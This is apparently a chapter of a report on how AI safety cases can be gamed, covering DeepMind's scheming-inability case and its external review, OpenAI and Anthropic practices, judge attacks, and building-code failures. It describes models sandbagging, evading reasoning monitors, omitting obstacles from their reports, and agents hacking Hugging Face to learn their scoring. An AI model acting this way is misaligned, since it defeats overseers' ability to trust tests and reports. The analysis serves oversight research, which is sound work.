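Barrett and colleagues proposed using a panel of language models instead of human assessors to estimate a probability for each leaf. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their estimates.

The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a technology futurist. In each round, every copy estimated the probability of an event. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers had varied least between rounds.

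Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The site had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the outcomes were already known. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme answers, and its members tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, although this narrowly missed statistical significance.

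A panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell strong claims from weak ones. If 40% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones will happen. The panel's results on the cyber template raise this concern. It estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters would hold up, and seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, although those defeaters covered very different doubts, including that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose biased tasks (66%). The eighth, that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning, got 19%.

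Ten repeat runs gave similar figures, with standard deviations of four to seven points. Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as a benefit, but it doesn't show that the figures are accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors, whatever roles they play. The validation used general news questions, but nobody can look up the right answer for most leaves of an AI safety case.

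The method would stop a developer from gaming the review by picking a lenient expert, but the developer could still try to influence the panel through the prompt. Barrett and colleagues suggest including some or all of the evidence for a claim in the description that the panel reads, and the developer writes that evidence. A regulator could fix the model, the settings and the prompt template, but the developer could still test different wordings of the evidence on a copy of the panel before submitting one.

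### Attacks on AI judges

Safety researchers often use language models to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. This is a different task from reviewing safety cases, but it shows how AI judges can fail when someone searches for outputs that score well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with 6,642 human-checked labels on answers that attackers had drawn out of several models. On average, the judges did little better than chance, although earlier validation had found that such judges agreed closely with people. The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the validation data and the answers tested, which came from attacks and other models and covered other subjects.

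The near-chance result applies to a difficult sample. The researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. They also found that agreement among judges was a poor guide to accuracy. On some topics the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels, so adding more judges to a panel might not have helped.

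One attack generates many answers and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. It appeared to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms, because repeated sampling had found answers that the judge wrongly rated as harmful.

A developer could do the same with drafts of a safety case. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge wrongly passes one flawed draft in twenty and that its errors on different drafts are independent. If a developer generates 50 flawed drafts, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real errors would be partly correlated, which would lower this figure. A human reviewer would notice 50 submissions, but with an automated judge they would go unnoticed unless the regulator limited and recorded the attempts. A developer with its own copy of the judge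 could make all the attempts in private.

These judges assessed short, harmful answers rather than long technical arguments, so their error rates do not carry over to safety cases. An author could still exploit a safety case reviewer by trying repeatedly, because this requires only that the reviewer makes mistakes and the author can see its verdicts.

### How well people spot flawed arguments

Most of the researchers who tested AI reviewers recommend keeping a human in charge, which assumes that people are good at finding flaws. There is little evidence that they are. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) counted 45 fallacies in three industrial safety cases. Their system safety conference paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, lists common errors for developers and regulators to look for and tries out the list on the three cases.

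Their study shows that real safety arguments contain errors. It doesn't measure how well reviewers find them, because nobody knows how many fallacies the three cases contained. A controlled experiment would plant known flaws in a safety case, give it to reviewers and count how many they find. It would also include sound cases to measure how often reviewers wrongly object.

None of the studies described here did this with people, but they do offer some evidence on how consistently people judge arguments. The two experts who marked GPT-4's defeaters agreed little more than chance on several parts of the task, and the students in Cyra and Górski's earlier experiment often changed their ratings when they judged the same argument again. Outside researchers have also reviewed real AI safety cases in depth, but without knowing which flaws the cases contained.

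Supervising an AI reviewer is a different task from reviewing a safety case, and Graydon and Lehman say nobody knows how well people do it. They worry that automation will make the necessary thinking harder to do properly and easier to skip. Bloomfield similarly argues that engineers come to understand a system partly by struggling to write its safety case. A tool that removes the struggle might produce a better document but leave the people who sign it knowing less about the system. He proposes evaluating a tool's effect on understanding separately from its effect on efficiency.

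### The missing experiment

These experiments tested reviewers on honest cases, compared models with human authors, or tested judges on a different kind of text. None had authors optimise a safety case against a scorer, with either free or restricted argument forms. A direct test would need systems whose safety the experimenters already know, such as AI models that thorough testing has shown to be above or below a danger threshold on hacking tasks.

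The experimenters could then pay writers, or instruct language models, to get the highest possible score for each system. One group could use any form of argument, and the other only the types of argument block that Assurance 2.0 allows. Reviewers who didn't know which systems were dangerous would score the safety cases, and a separate team would record whether each misleading step was in the claim, the structure, the evidence or the handling of the reviewer. If the restriction prevents gaming, it should lower the dangerous systems' scores without changing those of the safe ones. If it only shifts gaming to other parts of the case, the dangerous systems should score about the same, with the misleading steps now in the definitions, sideclaims and evidence.

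The experiment would have to be much larger than the ones so far. If 50% of the dangerous systems passed with free forms and 30% with restricted ones, the experimenters would need about 90 safety cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, whereas Yu and colleagues had four. Language models could now write that many cases cheaply, so most of the budget would pay for expert human reviewers' time.

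## What reviewers found in published AI safety cases

Reviews of published AI safety cases show what patient outsiders find in a document that a developer chose to publish, but they can't measure how good the reviewers are. The most detailed review is of a 2025 case from Google DeepMind.

### DeepMind's argument

An AI system that schemes covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. They didn't try to prove that the model's goals were good, which is much harder. Their argument assumes that the goals may be bad and holds that the model could do little about them:

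```
Claim: model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm,
       even if misaligned
|
+-- Claim 1: to cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs BOTH
|   top human-level stealth AND basic situational awareness
|     Support: expert consensus, threat modelling, examples
|
+-- Claim 2: the model lacks top human-level stealth,
    OR it lacks basic situational awareness
      Support: results on test tasks
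```

Stealth here means getting around human oversight without being noticed. Situational awareness means a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, for instance about being an AI system that people monitor. DeepMind considered three threats: sabotage of code, of research, and of decisions that people make with the model's help. It built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, some of which gave the model a chance to notice a restriction on itself and lift it. None of the models it tested reached a worrying level on either ability.

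The logic is valid, because harm that requires both abilities can't happen if one is missing. Claim 2 also scores higher because it needs only one of them to be missing. But 90% confidence that each ability is missing becomes 99% confidence in the claim only if the two sets of tests don't share a cause of failure, and a model that underperforms on purpose would make both sets unreliable.

### How the review worked

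*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they checked it against the rules of Assurance 2.0, modelled the system and its surroundings, traced routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case is inadequate. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset DeepMind's bias in the other direction. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

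Robin Bloomfield, who co-invented Assurance 2.0, is one of the paper's authors, and the project was partly a demonstration of the method. It is not strong evidence that the method finds more than careful reading does. By the team's own account, many of the later concerns had already appeared in the first round of notes, and the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. (They had studied the method the week before, which may have helped.)

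The reviewers could not tell what DeepMind had used the case for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as a research demonstration, some of the gaps they found are details that a research paper normally leaves out.

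### The concerns by route

Most of the reviewers' concerns fit the four routes a developer might exploit (claim, structure, evidence and reviewer), though the reviewers didn't sort them that way.

Reviewers found the claim in DeepMind's paper too broad and too vague. The paper's diagram rules out severe harm of any kind, but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. The diagram also uses "could not" where the abstract uses the weaker "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind did not define severe harm and had written elsewhere that society should decide the threshold, so the reviewers chose their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. "Internal deployment" was also unclear, since it might mean deployment to DeepMind's own staff or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search.

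The time limit was also loose. DeepMind applied the case to the model's immediate successors within four months. But planning, creativity and the ability to model other minds all contribute to stealth, and they also make a product more useful, so the developer spends those four months trying to improve the abilities that DeepMind claimed were missing.

The reviewers found that the case's structure had missing sideclaims, undefined terms and an either/or step that their notation doesn't allow. DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters and called them important, but still said the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. The reviewers never calculated a confidence score because the case had not passed the logical check.

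The reviewers' most serious structural objection concerns Claim 1, which rests on the premise that people under ordinary company oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees. They cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents resulted from access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls, without any stealth.

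The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its premise was about saboteurs. That wouldn't help much, because a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an honest mistake, and ordinary controls would have let it through.

To weigh the evidence, the reviewers compared likelihoods much as Good's measure does, but they reported the results in words because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. The two reviewers who did the weighing said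 that it forced them to think but that its output was not directly useful. This slightly weakens the hope that such measures could make reviewers more disciplined, since both favour the method.

Much of the gap between test and deployment arises because DeepMind tested only the language model. The reviewers divide a deployed system into eleven components, including the language model, the software that chains its actions together, its memory, its tools and the people who approve its work. The other components could make up for abilities that the model lacks. The model can learn where it is deployed from memory and prompts, and a chain of harmless-looking steps can hide a harmful one, so the full system might need less stealth than DeepMind assumed in its tests.

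DeepMind published no system model, hazard analysis or assessment of how critical the system was, so the reviewers had to produce their own before they could judge the argument. They write that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material. A developer trying to exhaust reviewers would omit the same things. But DeepMind did not choose these reviewers, so it could not have steered the case to lenient ones.

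In the reviewers' judgement, the evidence moderately supports a much narrower claim than the original, about how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved on a particular set of tasks. It does little to support a claim about what a deployed system could do. The narrower claim is the reviewers' own, not a revision by DeepMind.

Each of these weaknesses would help a developer who wanted an undeserved pass, but they don't prove intent, because an honest team might also produce them when writing one of the first documents of its kind. DeepMind released its tests for others to use and published doubts about its own argument, which someone gaming a review would have little reason to do. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit compared with other public justifications and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

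### Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed to writing something similar. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes its commitment to an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them to acceptable levels. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial run, the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which focused on Claude Opus 4. The report concluded that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

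This is a more modest conclusion than "could not", and it draws on evidence about the model's goals, limits on what it could do unnoticed, and safeguards around it, rather than inability alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and an internal team at Anthropic both reviewed the report. They accepted the overall level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence.

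METR had the advantage of the developer's cooperation, while DeepMind's critics had almost no cooperation but were independent of the company. A regulator would want both access and independence, but a developer that controls access can offer it in exchange for less independence.

METR's verdict makes it unclear how to score such a document. If reviewers doubt the argument and still accept its conclusion, they must be relying partly on what they already believe about the model. They may well be right, but a score for the argument would then differ from a judgement about the risk, and a pass mark has to follow one of them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a related criticism of the whole industry, that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, so talk of "auditing" them is premature.

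### OpenAI's practice and the incentives it creates

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star", while acknowledging that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

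By November 18, OpenAI had gone from describing safety cases as an aim to describing them as a practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it wrote, "We've introduced new processes such as safety cases", and said it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

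According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines, several executives should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The reviewers would include the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research leaders in charge of the run should also be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both should count in their performance reviews.

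Separate vetoes are a sound defence against a single persuadable reviewer. If each of three executives had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one of them stopped it. In practice the chance would be lower, because they would read the same document and work for the same company, which wants the run to continue. One of them may also be a research leader whose performance review depends on the case.

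The effect of that performance review depends on what it rewards. OpenAI's stated purpose is to make training teams push for safety themselves. The review could do that if managers gave credit for finding problems that delay a run, but giving credit for cases that pass would reward people for writing persuasive documents. Holmström and Milgrom's model of effort applies here, because a manager can easily see whether and when a case passed but can hardly see which doubts the case leaves out.

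Other guidelines also help but can be gamed. According to IT之家, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This stops a team from ignoring the alert, but the easiest way to keep a run going is then to acknowledge alerts quickly and investigate them slowly. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. A team could meet such a threshold by training a model to stop mentioning that it has noticed a test. OpenAI partly guards against this by keeping the model's written reasoning away from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach the model to clean up its reasoning. It also recommends storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

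These incentive effects are inferences from the rules, and there is little evidence yet of how people behave under them. In one decision that went against short-term commercial interest, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. But *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. A harder test would be a model that customers want but the safety case doesn't support.

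The guidelines also ask for written dissents, which need staff who feel safe writing them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were connected with safety concerns and said that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders can't settle who is right. But if colleagues take the dismissals as a warning, they will write fewer dissents, whatever the reason for the dismissals, and a safety case with no recorded dissent will look stronger.

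In November OpenAI gave outsiders a larger role by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments it described as complementing its safety cases. Apollo is to send six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but thinks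 their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Even so, the arrangement addresses the DeepMind reviewers' main complaint, that outsiders could not see the material behind the argument.

### When the system affects its own safety case

Unlike a bridge, a current AI model may detect that someone is testing it, and it may also help produce the evidence in its safety case or write the document.

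Test recognition weakens evidence in a way that simple arithmetic shows. In the earlier example of Good's measure, a low score on a careful test was 19 times as likely from a harmless model (95%) as from a dangerous one (5%). Now add some chance that the dangerous model recognises the test and deliberately scores low:

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test and hides its ability | Chance that it scores low | How many times likelier a low score is from a harmless model |
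|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.95 |

Running more tests doesn't fix this if the model recognises either all of them or none. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of recognising them all, low scores can't be more than ten times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, however many tests are run. The percentages are invented, but a limit of this kind applies to any such model.

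DeepMind's case is especially vulnerable to sandbagging because situational awareness is one of the two abilities it tests for. A model with plenty of it could recognise the test and fail on purpose, and the reviewers objected that DeepMind had not shown this wasn't happening. The argument is reasonable for weak models, because a model too weak to understand its situation is also too weak to plan a convincing failure. It becomes less reliable as models improve, and the test results alone aren't enough to tell when it has stopped working.

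By late 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the predecessor was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it. Counting a model's remarks about being tested would miss those cases. Cotra raises a related doubt about the alignment tests that companies report, because it is hard to tell whether training has improved the models or taught them to game the tests.

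Models have also tried to learn how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. If agents can access the grading, a good result may show only that they gained that access.

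Even an honest set of tests may depend on AI at other points. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as generating training data or grading other models, so they can undo the effects. OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from it. This is sensible, as few people could search as hard. But the evidence that the sandbox holds is then that the models didn't escape, which would also be the result if a model found a way out and hid it.

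The DeepMind reviewers described one risk pathway that extends this circle to a later model. A model that helps maintain safety tests slightly loosens a scoring threshold. The change passes because code reviewers trust the tool, and months later a more capable successor passes the weakened test. The DeepMind reviewers rated the plausibility of such pathways as low to moderate but rising. An ordinary bug could have the same effect without any bad intent by the model, and the successor's safety case would not mention it.

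Having a model write the safety case creates another opportunity for gaming. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. A model with that habit would leave defeaters out of a safety case, and the case would still read well. Human authors do this too, but a reviewer can interview them, check earlier drafts and hold them responsible. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that an organisation be the author of a case and take responsibility for it, though this doesn't ensure that anyone has checked what the model left out.

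### Critics and defenders

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, a centre of safety case research, object that AI developers write their safety cases too late. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because test flights don't crash. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because the developer tested it and found no problem. If AI developers don't adopt the practices behind safety cases in other industries, the record of those industries is no reason to expect the method to work for AI.

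This criticism bears on gaming because developers who start a safety case at the design stage can still change the system, but once the model is finished they can change only the document. OpenAI's decision to ask for safety documentation during training partly addresses the criticism. However, the September guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, and Feakins and colleagues also warn against splitting one system's safety among separate cases, since decisions in one stage affect the next.

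Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a more basic objection. His essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) argues that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't be able to show with high confidence that it is safe, and probably won't stop when they can't. He also thinks that writing safety cases, which starts from the conclusion that a system is safe, harms people's thinking, and that developers would do better to gather evidence about the risk.

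His colleague Buck Shlegeris, in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), associates safety cases with a world where developers are cautious enough to keep the risk of an AI takeover minimal. He thinks competition makes that world unlikely, so he asks what safety staff could achieve at a company in a hurry, or at one where only about ten people care about safety and have little power. In that setting, a safety case can do harm by making a rushed decision look careful.

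Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a badly made safety case. They say a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is what he asks for, and that his complaint resembles the warnings about paper safety that people in their own field have given for years. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't address his prediction about what hurried companies will do, and Feakins and colleagues' own survey suggests that AI developers have so far been producing bad safety cases.

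Buhl and colleagues start from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough, and present safety cases as one way to do so. The DeepMind review supports their view. Outsiders could challenge the premise about human oversight because DeepMind had written it down. If DeepMind had published only test scores, the same assumption would have gone unstated and reviewers would have had nothing to object to. This argument for safety cases is weaker when a case stays inside the company, because all its readers have an interest in its conclusion.

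A different worry is that nobody could write a sound case for a very capable system, even in good faith. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's full list of measures would be far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is uneasy about the measures' reliance on listing risks, and a list alone can't show that it is complete. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would make it harder to improve the record by redefining what counts as an incident.

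*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains why safety engineering may not transfer to AI. Long is a doctoral student in the same York research community as Feakins and colleagues, who think its lessons do carry over. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, then argue that it is safe in a specified environment when people use it as intended. A boundary drawn too tightly leaves some risks out of the argument, while one drawn too widely makes the designer answer for things nobody controls. Long argues that for a highly capable AI, even these first steps raise unsolved questions about how intelligent agents work. The DeepMind reviewers faced a practical version of the problem when they had to decide whether "the model" included its memory, its tools and the people watching it.

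## Building codes in New Zealand and England

England replaced detailed building rules with outcome-based ones in 1985, and New Zealand did the same in 1991. In both countries the outer walls of homes later failed on a large scale. New Zealand then tightened its outcome-based system, while England banned certain materials and later required safety cases for occupied towers. Because governments changed several things at once, neither history is a controlled experiment, but both show how builders and manufacturers behaved each time the way of proving a building safe changed.

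### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A 1986 review found New Zealand's building controls fragmented and costly, with little room for cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with broad objectives, such as protecting people from injury and preventing the spread of fire. Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004) describes how the new system worked. A government agency, the Building Industry Authority, issued "acceptable solutions" that a builder could follow to be sure of complying. A builder could also use another method if the body approving the work accepted that it met the objectives.

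That body was either the local council or a private certifier, whichever the developer preferred, and councils had to accept a private certifier's approval. The Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction. It also gave buyers no specific legal protection against defects, on the assumption that buyers would look after their own interests.

In the mid-1990s new homes began to leak, especially those with flat cladding panels or synthetic stucco. Water that got behind the cladding could not easily drain or dry out, and it rotted the timber frame. May cites reports of up to 18,000 affected houses, mostly around Auckland, as well as many apartment blocks. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

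The code's goals were part of the problem. The Hunn Report, one of two official inquiries, found that the code had no objective about providing shelter and too little detail about keeping out moisture. Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley argue in *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation* that outcome-based rules are easier to enforce when a regulator can observe the outcome directly. A wall that will leak in five years looks the same on completion as one that will last, so inspectors had to judge the building method instead. Most councils and certifiers had no way to judge the new claddings, and the Authority gave them little guidance, so approval depended on which council or certifier was asked.

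Developers took advantage of this. May describes how they could build where the council was lenient and then choose between the council and a private certifier. Councils that wanted development had little reason to be strict, and approval standards fell. The developers were gaming the reviewer without needing to misstate anything about the building.

Ignorance probably did more damage than gaming. Zuccollo and colleagues conclude that builders didn't know how uncertain the new materials and techniques were, and that buyers had little information about the risks. There was often nobody to pay for repairs. Several large Auckland building firms went into receivership, insurers stopped covering certifiers, and owners sued the councils.

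*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, traces the failure to a loss of shared knowledge. Under the old standards, building methods changed gradually, and the institutions behind the standards collected what people learned from mistakes. The 1991 system allowed much larger technological changes but sidelined those institutions, and no new ones replaced them.

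May doubts that prescriptive rules would have prevented the leaks, because similar claddings failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. But Vancouver suspended use of the cladding method until Canada had updated its code, and American code-writers revised their requirements after homeowners sued the manufacturers. In New Zealand the problem continued until it became a national crisis. May blames the way New Zealand ran its system, not outcome-based rules as such. The contrast with Vancouver is weaker than he suggests, because the leaks there also became a crisis, and British Columbia set up a commission of inquiry in 1998. A comparison with two other places also can't show how the claddings would have fared under New Zealand's old regime.

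Both official inquiries recommended keeping the outcome-based approach. New Zealand kept it in the regime it adopted in 2004 but made it more conservative. The new Act abolished the Building Industry Authority, made councils seek accreditation before they could approve building work, and introduced licences for builders. These reforms mostly changed who could approve a building and who was answerable for it, which developers had exploited.

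Zuccollo and colleagues suggest further measures for unproven methods. A government could give a building a qualified approval, so that buyers know its performance is uncertain. It could treat a new method as an explicit experiment and limit how many people bear the risk, or it could insure owners against regulatory failure.

### Peter May's comparison of four regimes

May compared New Zealand's building code with three American systems that had moved, at least partly, from prescribing methods to judging results. He drew on official documents and secondary sources. Because he chose the cases for their contrasts, they illustrate problems but don't show how common those problems are.

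| Regime | What firms had to show | Where it ran into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand buildings | That the building met broad objectives | Approving bodies could not judge new methods |
| US meat and poultry | That they had a plan for controlling contamination and followed it | Many inspectors lacked the technical training to check the plans |
| US fire safety | That a design coped with a set of imagined fires | Models of fire, and of how people behave in one, are unreliable |
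| US nuclear plants | That safety indicators stayed within limits | Some risks, such as poor security, are very hard to measure |

The food system is the closest to a safety case. Since 1997, each American meat plant has had to identify where contamination could enter, set limits at those points and monitor them. Government inspectors still look at carcasses, but much of their job is now to verify that the plant's own system works. May describes a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001 without inspectors acting against it. In summer 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak of *E. coli*.

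Regulators also tested for bacteria directly. They could set an enforceable limit for *Salmonella* because there was enough research to say what level was acceptable in different foods. They had no comparable data for *E. coli*, so the plants ran their own tests and inspectors mainly checked that the testing took place. Similar data are lacking for setting the danger threshold on AI hacking tasks.

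The other two cases show how uncomfortable officials are with stating an acceptable risk or relying on one. In a survey of American officials who help write building codes, only 20% were comfortable naming an acceptable number of deaths. At the US nuclear regulator, 60% of the staff who answered a question about the risk-based approach thought it would reduce safety margins.

May concludes that accountability for results is the "Achilles' heel" of outcome-based regulation. He thinks prescriptive rules also have an accountability problem, because inspectors tend to enforce whatever is easy to see. But if regulators can't observe or predict results, an outcome-based system may leave them with nothing to enforce.

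### How England's guidance became the rule

Before 1985, the building regulations in England and Wales specified materials and tests. The 1985 regulations stated only the required results, for example that external walls should adequately resist the spread of fire. The government moved the technical detail into guidance called Approved Documents, which builders did not have to follow if they could meet the requirement in another way.

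The first volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) explains why most builders followed the official guidance even though it was not mandatory. Under the Building Act 1984, a builder accused of breaking the regulations can point to compliance with an Approved Document as evidence in its favour. Designers, contractors and inspectors soon treated the guidance as if it were the law, and it became what the Inquiry calls "a de facto prescriptive code". The Inquiry thinks some of them cynically wanted the legal protection, but suspects many more were just comfortable with detailed rules.

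England therefore had outcome-based law but, in practice, prescriptive rules that few people checked against the outcome. The Class 0 fire rating shows how far the law and the rules could diverge. The rating moved from the regulations to the guidance in 1985. Tall buildings could use combustible cladding if its surface was Class 0.

| Year | How a layered panel could qualify as Class 0 |
|---|---|
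| 1965 | A very thin combustible surface on a non-combustible base, or a combustible core behind at least 3.2 mm of non-combustible material |
| 1972 | The surface passed a fire test together with whatever it was bonded to |
| 1976 | As in 1972, but with two fire tests |
| 1985 | The surface passed the two tests, with no statement that testers had to include the core |

The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a readily combustible plastic, between two 0.5 mm sheets of aluminium. The 1965 rule would have required a non-combustible layer about six times as thick as either sheet. Under the later definitions, a thin metal skin could help such a panel pass because the tests applied heat to its face. Officials made these changes, not manufacturers, so the history of the rating is mostly one of careless drafting, but manufacturers still got a label that was easier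 to earn than its name suggested.

Until 2006, the guidance for external walls also included a warning that combustible materials might be dangerous in tall buildings even if the surface met the standard. The 2006 edition kept a general warning about combustible materials but dropped the part about surfaces, so a designer who read only the guidance no longer had a clear reason to ask what was inside a Class 0 panel.

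### How manufacturers gamed the fire tests

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The Independent's *Grenfell Tower fire that killed 72* reported that the public inquiry concluded all the deaths were avoidable. The polyethylene in the cladding panels was the main reason the fire spread so fast, and the insulation boards behind them contributed.

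From 2006 the guidance let a builder show that a tall building's walls were safe either by following its rules for each part of the wall or by passing a large-scale test of the whole wall. For the test, a laboratory builds a wall at least eight metres high and burns a large stack of timber in a chamber at its base, to imitate flames coming out of a burning flat. The wall fails if sensors five metres above the chamber record a temperature rise of more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within a set 15-minute period. The company paying for the test chooses what goes into the wall, and a pass applies only to that exact wall.

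NHBC's *Acceptability of common wall constructions* (2017), from a large insurer and inspector of new homes, refers to an industry note that listed four ways to get approval for a tall building with combustible materials in its walls. A builder could use materials of limited combustibility for all the key parts, show that the complete wall had passed the large-scale test, submit a desktop study, or submit a fire engineer's analysis of the whole building.

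In a desktop study, which the UK government later renamed an "assessment in lieu of test", an expert argues from existing tests that an untested wall would also pass. This is a small safety case that, in Assurance 2.0 terms, makes a substitution, with the sideclaim that the differences between the tested and untested walls don't matter.

In effect, the industry had a list of permitted argument forms, and manufacturers could follow it while gaming the evidence that went into it.

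*The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), another volume of the Inquiry's report, describes how Arconic sold the Grenfell panels, Reynobond 55 PE. An earlier product, Reynobond 160 PE, had achieved Class 0 in 1997. The newer panel had a different type of polyethylene and different coatings, so the old result didn't apply to it, but Arconic relied on it anyway. In July 2006 its UK sales representative warned senior colleagues by email that this was misleading the market, and admitted that the company had sent customers certificates for other products to see if that would satisfy them.

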